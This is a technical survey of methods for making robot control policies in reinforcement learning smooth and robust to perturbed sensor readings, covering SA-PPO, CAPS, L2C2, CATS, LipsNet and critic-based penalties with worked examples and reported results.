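For some robots, a collision matters more than a low return. In safe reinforcement learning, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the goal is the highest return among policies whose expected total cost stays below a threshold κ. The worst case is then the highest expected cost that an attacker can cause. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that the usual attacks are unreliable for measuring this. If the walker must keep to a speed limit, for example, an attack that lowers its reward may make it safer by slowing it down.

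They proposed one attack that searches for false readings that maximise a critic's estimate of cost, and another that maximises its estimate of reward. If the second attack raises the best safe policy's return, it must also push the policy's cost over the limit κ, because a policy that earned more while staying safe would itself be the best safe policy. For the walker, this would mean false readings that make it run faster than the speed limit. An operator who watched only the return would see it rise above its nominal value, which would look like perfect robustness.

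Choosing similar actions in nearby states also limits the cost. Liu and colleagues prove a bound that grows with the budget and with how quickly the action distribution changes with the state. This bound has the same weakness as the bound on return. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, it is informative only if every allowed report changes the action distribution by at most about 0.0025 in total variation.

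## Penalising the largest change of action near each visited state

PPO and DDPG do nothing to keep the actor's output steady within B(s), so in 2020 Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to the loss. For each state in the batch, their algorithm searches B(s) for the report that changes the action most, then penalises the size of that change. They called this the state-adversarial (SA) penalty, and the algorithms that use it are SA-PPO and SA-DDPG.

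### The penalty for PPO

SA-PPO begins like ordinary PPO. The walking robot runs for 2,048 steps, the algorithm estimates the advantage of each action, and training then passes over the same states ten times in batches of 64. At each state s in a batch, the algorithm computes the mean torques μ(s) and looks for the false report ŝ that moves them furthest, measuring the shift at each joint i in units of its standard deviation σᵢ. The penalty at s is half the squared shift, added up over the joints:

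P(s) = ½ · max over ŝ in B(s) of Σ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ².

If the worst report moves the mean torque by 0.1 at the left knee and by 0.05 at the right, and σ is 0.2 at both, then P(s) = 0.125 + 0.031 = 0.156. Because σᵢ is the same in every state, P(s) equals the largest KL divergence that any report in B(s) can produce. The algorithm averages P(s) over the batch, multiplies it by λ and adds it to the clipped PPO loss.

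The robot collects its episodes with correct readings. The search for the largest change of action only feeds altered copies of those readings to the actor, so it needs no extra simulation.

Dividing by σᵢ² makes the penalty depend on how randomly the actor behaves. Halving σ quadruples the penalty for the same shift of the mean, so the penalty becomes stricter if the actor becomes less random during training. The division would also give the actor an incentive to keep σ large and act more randomly, but Zhang and colleagues remove that incentive by writing the penalty as a function of the mean's weights alone.

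The actor's weights determine the torques at both s and ŝ, so an update can reduce P(s) by changing either. Changing the action at s may move it away from the one that earns the most reward. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) uses the same penalty for a group of agents finding routes across a map, but treats the action distribution at s as a fixed "teacher", so the penalty's gradient passes only through the action distribution at ŝ. Because one network produces both actions, a change at ŝ usually still alters the output at s a little.

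### Where the penalty falls

Suppose an actor balances a pole by reading only its tilt s and applying a single torque with mean tanh(ks), which rises smoothly from −1 to 1 as s increases. k sets how abruptly the torque switches direction around s = 0. If the torque has a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is twice the square of the largest shift in the mean. With ε = 0.1, the reported tilt can differ from the true tilt by at most 0.1.

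At s = 0 and k = 10, the worst reported tilt is either 0.1 or −0.1. The mean torque changes from 0 by tanh(1) = 0.76 in size, so the penalty is 2 · 0.76² = 1.16. With k = 2, it changes by only tanh(0.2) = 0.20, and the penalty is 0.08. The table gives the penalty at other tilts.

| True tilt s | Penalty with k = 10 | Penalty with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 0.078 |
| 0.05 | 1.71 | 0.079 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.078 |
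| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 0.0000007 | 0.019 |

The penalty for the abrupt actor is concentrated where the torque switches direction. It peaks at a tilt of 0.05 because the attacker can move the reading to −0.05, across the steepest part of the torque curve. At a tilt of 0.5, the torque is already at its limit, and an error of 0.1 does not change it.

At 0.5 the gentle actor has the larger penalty, since its torque is still rising there. If training visited only tilts around 0.5, the abrupt actor would therefore have the lower average penalty. If it visited all tilts from −1 to 1 equally often, the average penalty would be about 0.20 for the abrupt actor (k = 10) and 0.03 for the gentle one (k = 2). The penalty discourages abrupt switches in proportion to how often the robot passes near them, so a switch in a region that the robot rarely visits adds almost nothing to the average.

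The calculation also does not account for whether the switch is useful. The abrupt actor may be better for a pole that falls quickly, because it applies 76 per cent of the full torque at a tilt of 0.1, where the gentle actor applies 20 per cent. A referee of the paper by Zhang and colleagues asked about tasks where the policy "really does need to change sharply" and suggested that the method would substantially harm the nominal return in those tasks. This is plausible in the pole example, because reducing the penalty near s = 0 means reducing k, which also weakens the correction when the readings are right.

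### The version for DDPG

DDPG's actor outputs a single action, so there is no σ to divide by. SA-DDPG therefore uses the distance d between the actions at s and ŝ, which is the square root of the summed squared changes in the torques.

Theorem 6 in Zhang and colleagues' paper multiplies d/σ by √(2/π), where σ belongs to the Gaussian noise they imagine around each action. This is twice the value under the usual definition of total variation, but the difference doesn't affect training, because λ absorbs any constant. A penalty with λ = 100 and their coefficient is the same as one with λ = 200 and the usual coefficient. Their pseudocode leaves out both the coefficient and σ, and the actor's loss becomes

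L = −E[ Q(s, π(s)) ] + λ · E[ max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖ ],

where ‖·‖ is the distance just described and the states come from the buffer.

SA-DDPG penalises the distance itself, while SA-PPO penalises its square. For the pole at s = 0, SA-DDPG's penalty is 0.76 for the abrupt actor and 0.20 for the gentle one, a ratio of about 4, whereas the ratio for SA-PPO is 15. The gradient of the square shrinks with the shift, so SA-PPO reduces large shifts strongly but has almost no effect on small ones. SA-DDPG's penalty has the same gradient with respect to the distance for any nonzero shift, so it acts as strongly on small shifts as on large ones.

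Both algorithms introduce the perturbation budget ε gradually. SA-PPO raises it steadily from zero over the first three quarters of training. SA-DDPG trains for a million steps without the penalty, raises ε over the next half million, and keeps it at its full value for the last half million. The gradual start probably prevents the actor from learning to ignore its observations before it has learned the task.

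### Searching with noisy gradient steps

The difficult part of the computation is the maximum over B(s). A neural network's output can rise and fall many times within the box, and no formula gives the worst point. The obvious method is to start at s and repeatedly move ŝ in the direction that increases the shift, but this fails at the first step. The shift is zero at ŝ = s and positive around it, so s is the bottom of a valley and the gradient of the squared shift there is zero. (For SA-DDPG's unsquared distance the valley comes to a point, where the gradient is undefined.)

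Zhang and colleagues' cheaper solution is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, which adds random noise to every step:

ŝ ← proj( ŝ + η·∇R(ŝ) + √(2η/β)·ξ ).

Here R(ŝ) is the squared shift at ŝ, η is the step size, ξ is standard Gaussian noise and β controls the amount of noise. The function proj moves any reading outside B(s) back to the edge. SA-PPO takes ten such steps with η = ε/10, and SA-DDPG takes five with η = ε/5.

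For the pole at s = 0 with k = 10, noise that moves the report to 0.01 is enough, because the penalty there has a slope of about 3.9 and the next steps move the report to the edge of the box. The method is less reliable at s = 0.05. The worst report is −0.05, with a penalty of 1.71. But if the noise moves the report to the right, the gradient steps move it on to 0.15, where the penalty is only 0.39. With small noise this would happen about half the time.

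SGLD therefore gives a lower bound on the true maximum. The penalty can look small because the actor's actions now change little between nearby states, or because the search failed to find the largest change. Minimising a lower bound guarantees nothing about the maximum, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

The search in the original SA-PPO experiments was also weaker than the formula suggests. In 2026 Andam and colleagues reported that the code scaled the noise incorrectly, so the noise nearly vanished early in training, when ε was still small. Without noise, the search stays at the visited state, where the change of action is zero. Most later codebases build on the original code and inherited the error, so much published work on SA-PPO used a penalty close to zero at the start of training.

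Andam and colleagues search differently, using power iteration. It moves s by a tiny amount in a random direction, computes the gradient there, and jumps to the corner of B(s) given by the gradient's signs. One such step found larger shifts than ten steps of SGLD. Both methods can only underestimate the maximum, so the larger result is closer to it. At s = 0.05, power iteration could still step in the wrong direction.

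The idea comes from virtual adversarial training, which penalises the largest change in a classifier's output near each training example. A referee of the paper by Zhang and colleagues called their penalty "exactly the same regularizer". In the published version, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two look similar but justify theirs by the bound on return, which has no counterpart in classification.

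Searching takes time because every update changes the actor, and the perturbed state that previously changed the action most may no longer do so. With two million steps of experience and ten passes over each state, an algorithm that repeats the search in every pass does about 20 million searches in one training run. At ten gradient steps per search, that is 200 million gradient computations. *RobustRLlib* uses only two steps per search when it combines the penalty with training against a learned attacker.

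Another way to save time is to train a network to do the search. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting*, used PPO to control flying vehicles that collect data from sensors on the ground. A second network takes the true state and is trained to output a nearby state that changes the actor's output as much as possible. The search then needs only one network evaluation per state, but the second network must be updated as the actor changes, and it too can only underestimate the maximum change.

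### Bounding the maximum from above

Convex relaxation avoids the search by computing a range that is certain to contain the actor's output for every reported state in B(s). Training then reduces the penalty at the ends of that range.

The simplest version is interval bound propagation. It starts from the range of each reading, s − ε to s + ε, and computes a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. Each range contains every value the unit can take, but it can be much too wide. Suppose two hidden units both compute tanh(10s) and the output is their difference, which is always zero. With s = 0 and ε = 0.1, each unit lies between −0.76 and 0.76. Interval bound propagation treats the units as if they could vary independently, so it gives the output a range of −1.52 to 1.52.

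A tighter version encloses each curved activation function between two straight lines and works backwards from the output, which preserves some of these cancellations. Zhang and colleagues mix the two versions because interval bounds alone are known to make training unstable. The result is a lower and an upper limit on each mean torque. For each joint, Andam and colleagues take the limit further from μᵢ(s), square its distance from μᵢ(s) and divide by 2σᵢ². They then add up the joints to get the penalty. This overestimates the true maximum a second time, since the perturbed state that moves the left knee furthest may not be the one that moves the right hip furthest.

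In return, the method guarantees an upper bound on the change of action. If the computed penalty at s is 0.1, no report in B(s) can produce a KL divergence above 0.1. Minimising the bound therefore limits the true maximum, although the actor with the smallest bound may not have the smallest maximum. Some of the training effort goes into making the network easy to bound. When Andam and colleagues tracked both estimates in the same training run, the convex bound was far larger than the shift that SGLD found.

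The guarantee does not take especially long to compute. Zhang and colleagues estimate that interval bounds take about twice as much computation as evaluating the network, and the tighter bounds about three times as much in an efficient implementation. Ten steps of SGLD require ten evaluations and ten gradients. In practice the two methods take similar amounts of time. On Atari games, where a larger network takes images as input and there is no actor, ordinary training took about 15 hours, training with a gradient search 40, and training with convex relaxation 50. The networks for simulated robots are small, and running the simulator takes up much of the training time. Andam and colleagues found that SA-PPO with convex relaxation took 86 per cent longer than ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah.

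The same bounds can certify the finished policy, and they are far tighter for penalised actors than for ordinary ones. For the PPO walker, Zhang and colleagues certified an average KL divergence of at most 0.098 with the penalty and 31.6 without it. For Humanoid, the figures were 3.5 and 925,140. On the DDPG walker, the penalty reduced the certified range of a torque from 0.82 to 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. Part of the difference arises because training with convex relaxation made the penalised actors easier to bound tightly, whereas the limits for ordinary actors are often too wide to be informative.

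Even the PPO walker's certificate of 0.098 is about 500 times too large for the performance-gap theorem to give a useful bound at γ = 0.99. Any robustness the walker shows under attack is therefore an experimental result.

### The same penalty as an aid to learning

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020) independently developed nearly the same penalty in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, but they wanted agents to learn from less experience. A large network can represent very many policies, and much of the training data goes into ruling out bad ones. In many physical tasks, similar states lead to similar next states, so the best policy should usually choose similar actions in similar states. Penalising abrupt changes in action therefore narrows the search to policies that are more likely to be good. The argument is weaker when, for example, a foot is hitting the ground,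 because a small difference in height decides whether there is contact.

They call the method SR²L, for smooth regularised reinforcement learning, and apply it to DDPG and to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that sets a hard limit on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. For TRPO, the penalty at a visited state is the largest value in B(s) of the Jeffreys divergence,

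½·KL(P‖Q) + ½·KL(Q‖P),

where P and Q are the action distributions at the visited state and the nearby one. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays the same when P and Q change places.

The symmetry matters only if the standard deviation varies between states. For two Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.25, the KL divergence is 0.81 in one direction and 0.32 in the other, so an algorithm has to choose a direction or average the two, which gives 0.56. In the experiments of Shen and colleagues, σ is the same in every state, so both directions give the same value and the Jeffreys divergence is identical to the KL divergence in SA-PPO. Shen and colleagues write the Gaussian version without the factor of ½, another constant that λ absorbs. The actor of Wu and colleagues outputs a separate σ for each state, so there the direction would matter.

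For DDPG's actor, SR²L uses the squared distance between the two actions, so it penalises small shifts less than SA-DDPG does. Another variant penalises changes in the critic's estimates instead of the actor's output. The search starts from a random point in B(s) to avoid the zero gradient, then takes ten gradient steps of size 0.2ε without further noise.

The two methods also differ in how ε is chosen. In SA-PPO, it represents the size of the sensor errors the robot should withstand. Shen and colleagues tune it as a hyperparameter, searching between 0.00001 and 0.1 for good results. A policy trained with a very small ε may learn faster, but its penalty gives little evidence of how it handles errors of 0.05.

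### The results reported in 2020

Shen and colleagues trained ten policies per method and task for 500,000 steps each. With the penalty, TRPO reached a higher average nominal return on all four tasks, and its results varied less between training runs. The penalty mainly improved the best runs on the walker and the four-legged Ant, and the worst runs on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot. It also improved DDPG. The paper presents these results as learning curves.

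They then perturbed the state observations in Swimmer and HalfCheetah, once with uniform random noise and once by choosing the observation that changes the action most. The penalised policies' return fell more slowly as the perturbation grew. But the second perturbation is in effect the MAD attack, so the results under it are weak evidence of robustness.

Zhang and colleagues tested more thoroughly, attacking each agent with random noise, the critic attack, MAD, Robust Sarsa and a combination of the last two. The table gives the nominal return, then the return under the strongest of the five attacks. The agent balances a pole on a cart in Inverted Pendulum and moves the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target in Reacher, where scores are negative.

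| Task | Ordinary algorithm | SA penalty with SGLD | SA penalty with convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| PPO, walker | 4,619 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |
| DDPG, Ant | 1,487 / 142 | 2,186 / 2,007 | 2,254 / 1,820 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 3,302 / 606 | 3,068 / 1,609 | 3,128 / 1,202 |
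| DDPG, walker | 1,870 / 790 | 3,318 / 1,210 | 4,540 / 1,986 |
| DDPG, Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 / 92 | 1,000 / 423 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| DDPG, Reacher | −4.4 / −27.9 | −5.4 / −12.1 | −5.2 / −12.4 |

The return under attack rose in every row, with either way of computing the maximum. Training on attacked states, included for comparison, mostly did not raise it. The nominal return fell a little for Reacher, for Hopper with DDPG and for the walker with PPO and convex relaxation. Elsewhere it stayed the same or rose.

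The gains were most striking on Humanoid, where SA-PPO with SGLD raised nominal return from PPO's 5,271 to 6,624 and return under the strongest attack from 884 to 6,074. Zhang and colleagues trained each kind of agent at least 15 times, and the median SA-PPO agent was consistently better than the median PPO agent, so luck in a single training run doesn't explain the nominal gain.

The tuning of the ordinary agent may explain part of the gap. PPO with its published settings scored only about 2,000 on Humanoid. Zhang and colleagues raised this to about 5,000 by searching for better learning rates, and further tuning might have closed more of the gap. SA-PPO reached scores similar to those in the table even with the old settings, so the penalty seems to have made learning less sensitive to these choices. This fits Shen and colleagues' argument that smoothness helps an agent learn. Poor training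 probably also explains some of the penalty's large effect on the DDPG walker. The ordinary DDPG agent scored 1,870, with a standard deviation of 1,418 between episodes, while PPO reached 4,619 on the same robot.

SGLD unexpectedly gave a higher return under attack than convex relaxation for all three PPO robots and for Ant and Hopper with DDPG, even though it has no guarantee and its noise was faulty. Convex relaxation did clearly better only on the DDPG walker and Inverted Pendulum. This may be because its upper bound is loose, which would penalise the actor for changes that no perturbed state can cause and push it unnecessarily far from good behaviour. The evidence is thin because each result comes from one agent, but the DDPG agents are at least representative, as each had the median return under attack among 11 training runs.

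Stronger attacks than these five came later. Andam and colleagues tested an SA-PPO walker with a nominal return of 6,129 against their full set of learned attackers, and the strongest reduced its return to 401.

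## Penalising changes of action at sampled neighbours and successive states

The SA penalty is slow to compute because it requires a search of B(s) at every update. A faster penalty skips the search and compares the action at a visited state with the action at one other state, either a random neighbour or the state that the robot reached next. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) introduced CAPS (conditioning for action policy smoothness), the version that most later work builds on. The paper addresses jitter rather than false readings. Learned controllers for a four-rotor drone changed the motor commands so rapidly that the motors could overheat.

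### The two terms of CAPS

CAPS adds a temporal term and a spatial term to the actor's loss:

L = L_return + λ_T · E‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ + λ_S · E‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖.

The temporal term is the distance between the actions at two successive states. The spatial term is the distance between the actions at s_t and at a neighbour s̄_t, which the algorithm draws from a Gaussian centred on s_t. The user sets the spread of that Gaussian to match the expected sensor noise. Computing each term requires the actor's output at only one more state.

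Mysore and colleagues use a very simple task to illustrate the problem they wanted to fix. The agent sees its distance s from a goal and moves by a, so the best action is always a = s. TD3 learned a nearly binary policy that moved the agent hard in one direction or the other, making it oscillate around the goal. With CAPS, the learned actions were close to a = s.

The jitter score is a weighted average of the amplitudes of the frequencies in an episode's actions. Higher frequencies get more weight, so a lower score means smoother control. Across 11 agents trained for each combination of four algorithms and four simulated tasks, CAPS lowered the mean jitter score in all 16 combinations. Mean return rose on Ant with every algorithm, such as from 3,735 to 4,257 with PPO. It fell on a pendulum task with three of the four algorithms because the smoother agents took longer to reach the goal.

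They also trained drone controllers with each term alone. In simulation, the average error in following the pilot's commands was 11.4 degrees per second with the temporal term, 16.7 with the spatial term and 9.3 with both. The spatial term alone gave less jitter than the temporal term alone, but also less accurate control.

CAPS and its successors are mostly tested for jitter and return, sometimes with random noise in the readings. None of the main experiments described below includes an attacker. Low jitter is weak evidence of robustness, because the jitter score depends on how the torques change along the robot's actual path, while an attacker can push the readings in any direction within B(s). A walker's torques could change gently throughout its gait and still jump when the torso's tilt is misreported by 0.05.

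### What a random neighbour misses

When the state has only one reading, penalising a random neighbour works almost as well as searching for the worst one. For the pole-balancing actor with k = 10 at a tilt of zero, the SA-PPO penalty is 1.16 at the worst report in B(s) and averages 0.48 at a neighbour drawn uniformly from B(s). A larger λ can compensate for the smaller average.

With 17 readings, the difference between the largest and average squared changes depends on how the actor uses the readings, for the same reason that an attack shifts a torque further than random noise does. If a torque responds linearly to the readings, the largest squared change within B(s) is 3 times the average at uniform random neighbours when one reading carries all the weight, and 51 times when all 17 carry equal weight, so no single λ corrects both cases. A sampled penalty is therefore weaker, relative to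 the largest change, for an actor that responds a little to every reading. This kind of actor is also the most vulnerable to an attacker who can shift every reading.

Random sampling can also miss dangerous perturbations. Suppose a knee torque reverses once the average error across the 17 readings exceeds ε/2. An attacker can cross this threshold by raising every reading by ε, but a uniform random neighbour crosses it only about once in 9,000 draws. PPO uses each state about ten times, so the sampled penalty would almost never include the reversal at that state. A gradient search would be much more likely to find it, provided that the torque starts to change before the threshold.

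In return, random sampling saves all the computation that SGLD spends on searching around each state.

### Better neighbours and better differences

The spread of the Gaussian in CAPS is the same in every state, and a good value for one task may be poor for another. Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, made the region depend on how the robot is moving. L2C2 (locally Lipschitz continuous constraint) draws each reading of the neighbour from

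s̃ᵢ = sᵢ + uᵢ(s′ᵢ − sᵢ), with uᵢ uniform between −1 and 1,

where s′ is the next state. If a knee angle changes by 0.04 during a step and the torso's height by 0.001, the neighbours differ from s by up to 0.04 in the angle and 0.001 in the height. L2C2 also gives close neighbours up to 100 times the weight of distant ones, so the actor can still behave differently further away.

Kobayashi tested L2C2 and CAPS on simulated robots with slightly noisy readings. On Ant, the policy scored 2,724 without a penalty, 2,763 with L2C2 and 911 with CAPS. The CAPS policy's actions had almost stopped changing. Kobayashi ran CAPS with the default settings from its published code, although Mysore and colleagues had tuned it for each task. The result therefore shows that CAPS is sensitive to its settings, not that it cannot work on Ant.

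The moving region can be too small to cover sensor errors. At the top of a stride the torso's height hardly changes, so L2C2 barely compares actions at different heights, but the height reading can still be off by as much as before. Kobayashi also acknowledges that L2C2 averages the change over the region, although the theory requires the largest change, and suggests that an adversarial search for neighbours would fix this but require more computation during training.

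The temporal term of CAPS has a different fault, because it penalises any change of action, however purposeful. Imagine a torque that goes 0, 0.1, 0.2 over three steps, and another that goes 0, 0.1, 0. CAPS gives both sequences the same penalty, although one is a steady push and the other a twitch. Grad-CAPS, which Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, penalises changes in the difference instead:

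‖(a_t − a_{t−1}) − (a_{t+1} − a_t)‖.

This is zero for the steady push and 0.2 for the twitch. The method also divides this value by roughly the total movement from a_{t−1} to a_{t+1}, so that the actor can't lower the penalty just by making all its movements smaller. The method has no spatial term.

On HalfCheetah, adding CAPS to SAC reduced the average return from 13,060 to 10,126, whereas the return with Grad-CAPS was 13,092. However, Grad-CAPS reduced the average step-to-step change of action by only 10 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for CAPS, so its higher return probably comes partly from smoothing less. On Humanoid, Grad-CAPS reduced this change by 34 per cent and had a slightly higher return than SAC alone.

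Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, objected that both CAPS and L2C2 generate neighbours that the robot may never reach. Their method, ASAP, treats two states as neighbours if both could have followed from the same previous state. It gives the actor a second output that predicts, from s_{t−1}, the average action the robot will take at the next step. The spatial term then pulls the action at s_t towards that prediction. ASAP keeps the Grad-CAPS term as its temporal term.

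With PPO, ASAP reduced Hopper's jitter score from 1.71 to 0.18 and the walker's from 1.76 to 0.35. Most of the reduction came from the Grad-CAPS term, which lowered the scores to 0.24 and 0.54 when used alone. Hopper's return fell from 2,902 to 2,691 and the walker's rose from 2,654 to 3,128, but returns varied by about 1,000, so neither change means much.

Using only real states makes sense for reducing jitter, but it is a weakness against false readings. A broken or attacked sensor can report a combination of angles and velocities that the robot never produces. ASAP puts no penalty on what the actor does in such states, whereas the artificial neighbours in CAPS cover some of them.

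### Why the original L2C2 smoothed so little

Later users found that L2C2 often had little effect, and several robotics groups adopted a simplified version. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, traced the small effect to three choices in the original implementation.

L2C2 weights each neighbour by its distance, which it measures by the most-shifted reading on a scale where 1 is the edge of the region. With 17 readings drawn at random, at least one is usually near the edge, and the average distance is 17/18, or 0.94, so almost every neighbour gets nearly the minimum weight. The new version, L2C2-v2, raises the distance to a power that grows with the number of readings and is about 15 for the walker. A neighbour at 0.9 then counts as 0.2 away, which raises its weight about fourfold.

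The original also measures the change of action with the Hellinger distance, which can't exceed 1. Once two action distributions barely overlap, moving them a little closer hardly changes the distance, so the gradient is close to zero. For Gaussians with the same σ, the gradient of the squared distance is 18 times weaker when the means are 6σ apart than when they are 2σ apart. The penalty was therefore weakest at the most abrupt changes. Kobayashi and Yamanaka replaced it with a KL divergence, whose gradient is three times stronger at 6σ than at 2σ.

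The remaining fault is averaging over the batch, which treats a dangerous jump in one state like a small change in another. L2C2-v2 uses

T · log Σ exp(xᵢ/T),

where xᵢ is the weighted penalty at state i and T is the batch average. If four states have penalties of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the largest then gets 71 per cent of the weight in the gradient, up from 25 per cent under a plain average.

This is a step towards worst-case training, but it differs from what the performance-gap theorem requires. In the version by Andam and colleagues, it is enough to average the largest change within each B(s) over visited states. L2C2-v2 concentrates on the worst comparisons in the batch but still tries only one random neighbour per state.

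The new version reduced jitter in all six combinations of three tasks and two algorithms, and raised the return in five, with 20 training runs per combination. Removing any one of the three changes made the results clearly worse. The original L2C2 had almost no effect on jitter. Kobayashi and Yamanaka suggest that its earlier successes came indirectly from a penalty it also places on the value function. This explanation is doubtful, because Kobayashi had removed that penalty in 2022 and found little difference.

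On Ant, where the aim is to run as fast as possible, raising the weight of the new penalty made SAC's actions smoother but lowered its return.

### Whether a temporal penalty is enough

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a temporal penalty can make the actor less sensitive to noise, contrary to the assumption behind all the spatial terms. If two states u and v both lead to the same next state s′, the temporal penalty pulls the actions at u and v towards the action at s′. The two actions therefore move closer together, although the algorithm never compares them.

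Let L_T be the average squared difference between successive actions, and let L_S be the average squared difference between the actions at two random states that share a next state. Then

L_S ≤ 2L_T.

The proof starts with all the states that lead to a given s′. The average squared distance of their actions from the action at s′ is at least their average squared distance from their own mean, because the mean minimises average squared distance. The average squared distance from the mean is half the average squared difference between two of the actions. Averaging over s′ gives the inequality.

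The theorem covers only states that share a next state, and Ahn and colleagues assume that nearby states often do. Two recorded transitions almost never end in exactly the same state, so the researchers tested the idea on transitions that ended in very similar states. Their method, CATS, uses only a squared temporal penalty. With PPO, it reduced the average squared difference between the actions at these transitions' starting states from 0.384 to 0.006 on Hopper and from 0.535 to 0.038 on the walker.

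CATS raises the penalty weight steadily from zero during training, so that the robot can learn the task before it has to move smoothly. On Ant with SAC, this gave a return of 4,251, compared with 3,656 without a penalty and 2,572 with the full weight from the start. CATS also increased training time by 19.8 per cent, the smallest increase among the six methods timed. The largest was 83.5 per cent.

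When Ahn and colleagues strengthened the spatial and temporal terms of CAPS separately until the actions were equally smooth, the temporal term preserved much more return at the smoothest settings. They attribute this to the temporal term limiting changes only along directions in which the robot moves, where keeping the same action for another step is often harmless, whereas the spatial term limits changes in every direction, including those where the robot needs to react.

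However, an attacker can choose the directions that the robot seldom takes. CATS made the actors less sensitive to random noise, but this sensitivity is averaged over directions, and an actor with a low average can still react sharply to a particular combination of errors. Ahn and colleagues also tried adding noise to the next state before comparing the actions, which further reduced sensitivity on two tasks but also reduced return.

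### Limits built into the network

These penalties discourage abrupt changes of action but don't rule them out. The alternative is to build the actor so that its action can't change abruptly, by limiting its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that causes it. Computing this constant exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. An upper bound is easy to obtain, though. With the usual activation functions, it is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input.

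Spectral normalisation rescales each layer to control its stretching factor. If no layer stretches its input, the torques cannot move further than the readings do. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 on each of 17 readings can shift them by a total distance of at most 0.05 · √17 = 0.21, so the torques also move by at most 0.21. Unlike a penalty, this guarantee covers postures that the robot never visited in training. However, the bound of 0.21 is still far above the roughly 0.0025 that the performance-gap theorem would need at γ = 0.99.

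The disadvantage is that the limit is equally strict in every state. The pole-balancing actor with k = 10 has a slope of 10 around the upright position, so a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can't represent it, even if an abrupt correction is the right one. LipsNet (2023) lets the limit vary with the state. It computes how strongly the actor's output responds to each reading and rescales the output accordingly, but must do so at every step while the robot is running. Its successor, LipsNet++, adds a filter and penalises the response during training instead of rescaling the output.

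Penalties can still help a network with a built-in limit, such as LipsNet. When Kwak and Hwang added the ASAP penalty to LipsNet on Hopper, the jitter score fell from 0.84 to 0.38 and the return rose from 2,798 to 3,105.

Ahn and colleagues compared most of these methods on the walker, adding uniform noise to the readings. The table gives the return for PPO and expresses the largest error as a fraction of each reading's ordinary spread.

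| Method | No noise | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 3,510 | 3,706 | 2,851 | 1,652 |
| CAPS | 3,626 | 3,599 | 3,327 | 2,398 |
| L2C2 | 3,342 | 3,353 | 2,429 | 1,554 |
| ASAP | 3,754 | 3,547 | 2,941 | 2,079 |
| LipsNet++ | 2,344 | 2,567 | 2,425 | 2,109 |
| CATS | 4,071 | 3,939 | 3,384 | 2,427 |

LipsNet++ lost only 10 per cent of its return at the highest noise level, compared with 53 per cent for PPO alone, but it started from the lowest score. CAPS and CATS scored higher than LipsNet++ at that noise level. L2C2 did no better than PPO alone, as might be expected from the three faults in its implementation. Most of the 95 per cent intervals extend several hundred points on each side, so the ranking of the better methods is uncertain.

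The noise levels are high for attack research, where the walker's usual budget is 0.05. Even so, the ordinary PPO walker scored higher under noise ten times that size than Zhang and colleagues' own PPO walker scored against their learned attacker at the usual budget.

### How a jagged critic makes a jagged actor

The actors in DDPG, TD3 and SAC learn by following the critic's gradient with respect to the action. If that gradient points in opposite directions in two neighbouring states, the actor will learn very different actions for them. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* that penalising the actor "treats the symptom rather than the cause". The argument doesn't apply directly to PPO, whose critic learns only V.

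When the action is a single torque, the critic's preferred torque a* in state s is at the peak of Q, where the slope of Q with respect to torque is zero. Suppose a small change in the state changes the slope at a* by u. If the peak has curvature b, the slope is now zero at a torque about u/b away, and this is the new preferred torque. With u = 0.1, the preferred torque moves by about 0.05 if b = 2 and by about 0.5 if b = 0.2. A small change in the critic can therefore change the action a lot when the peak is flat.

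With several torques, the same reasoning bounds the Lipschitz constant of the preferred action by M/μ, where M is the fastest rate at which the action gradient changes with the state and μ is the smallest curvature of the peak in any direction.

The critic penalty in SR²L, the method of Shen and colleagues, limits changes in the value of Q between nearby states rather than changes in its slope, so the preferred action can still change sharply. Suppose Q has two peaks, one of height 10.00 at full torque to the left and one of height 9.99 at full torque to the right, and the heights are swapped in a neighbouring state. Q changes by only 0.01 at each peak, but the preferred torque jumps from one extreme to the other.

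PAVE (policy-aware value-field equalization), the method of Lee, Kwak and colleagues, adds three terms to the critic's loss and leaves the actor's loss alone. Two of them reduce M:

E‖∇ₐQ(s + ξ, a) − ∇ₐQ(s, a)‖² and E‖∇ₐQ(s′, a) − ∇ₐQ(s, a)‖²,

where ∇ₐ is the gradient with respect to the action, ξ is Gaussian noise and s′ is the next state. They play the same roles as the spatial and temporal terms of CAPS, but they compare slopes of the critic and not actions.

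A completely flat critic would make both terms zero, but it would give the actor no gradient to follow. PAVE's curvature safeguard prevents this. For each stored transition, the algorithm picks a random direction in action space and measures the second derivative of Q along it. This derivative is negative at a well-defined peak, so the loss adds a penalty whenever it is above −δ, where δ is the smallest curvature the user will accept.

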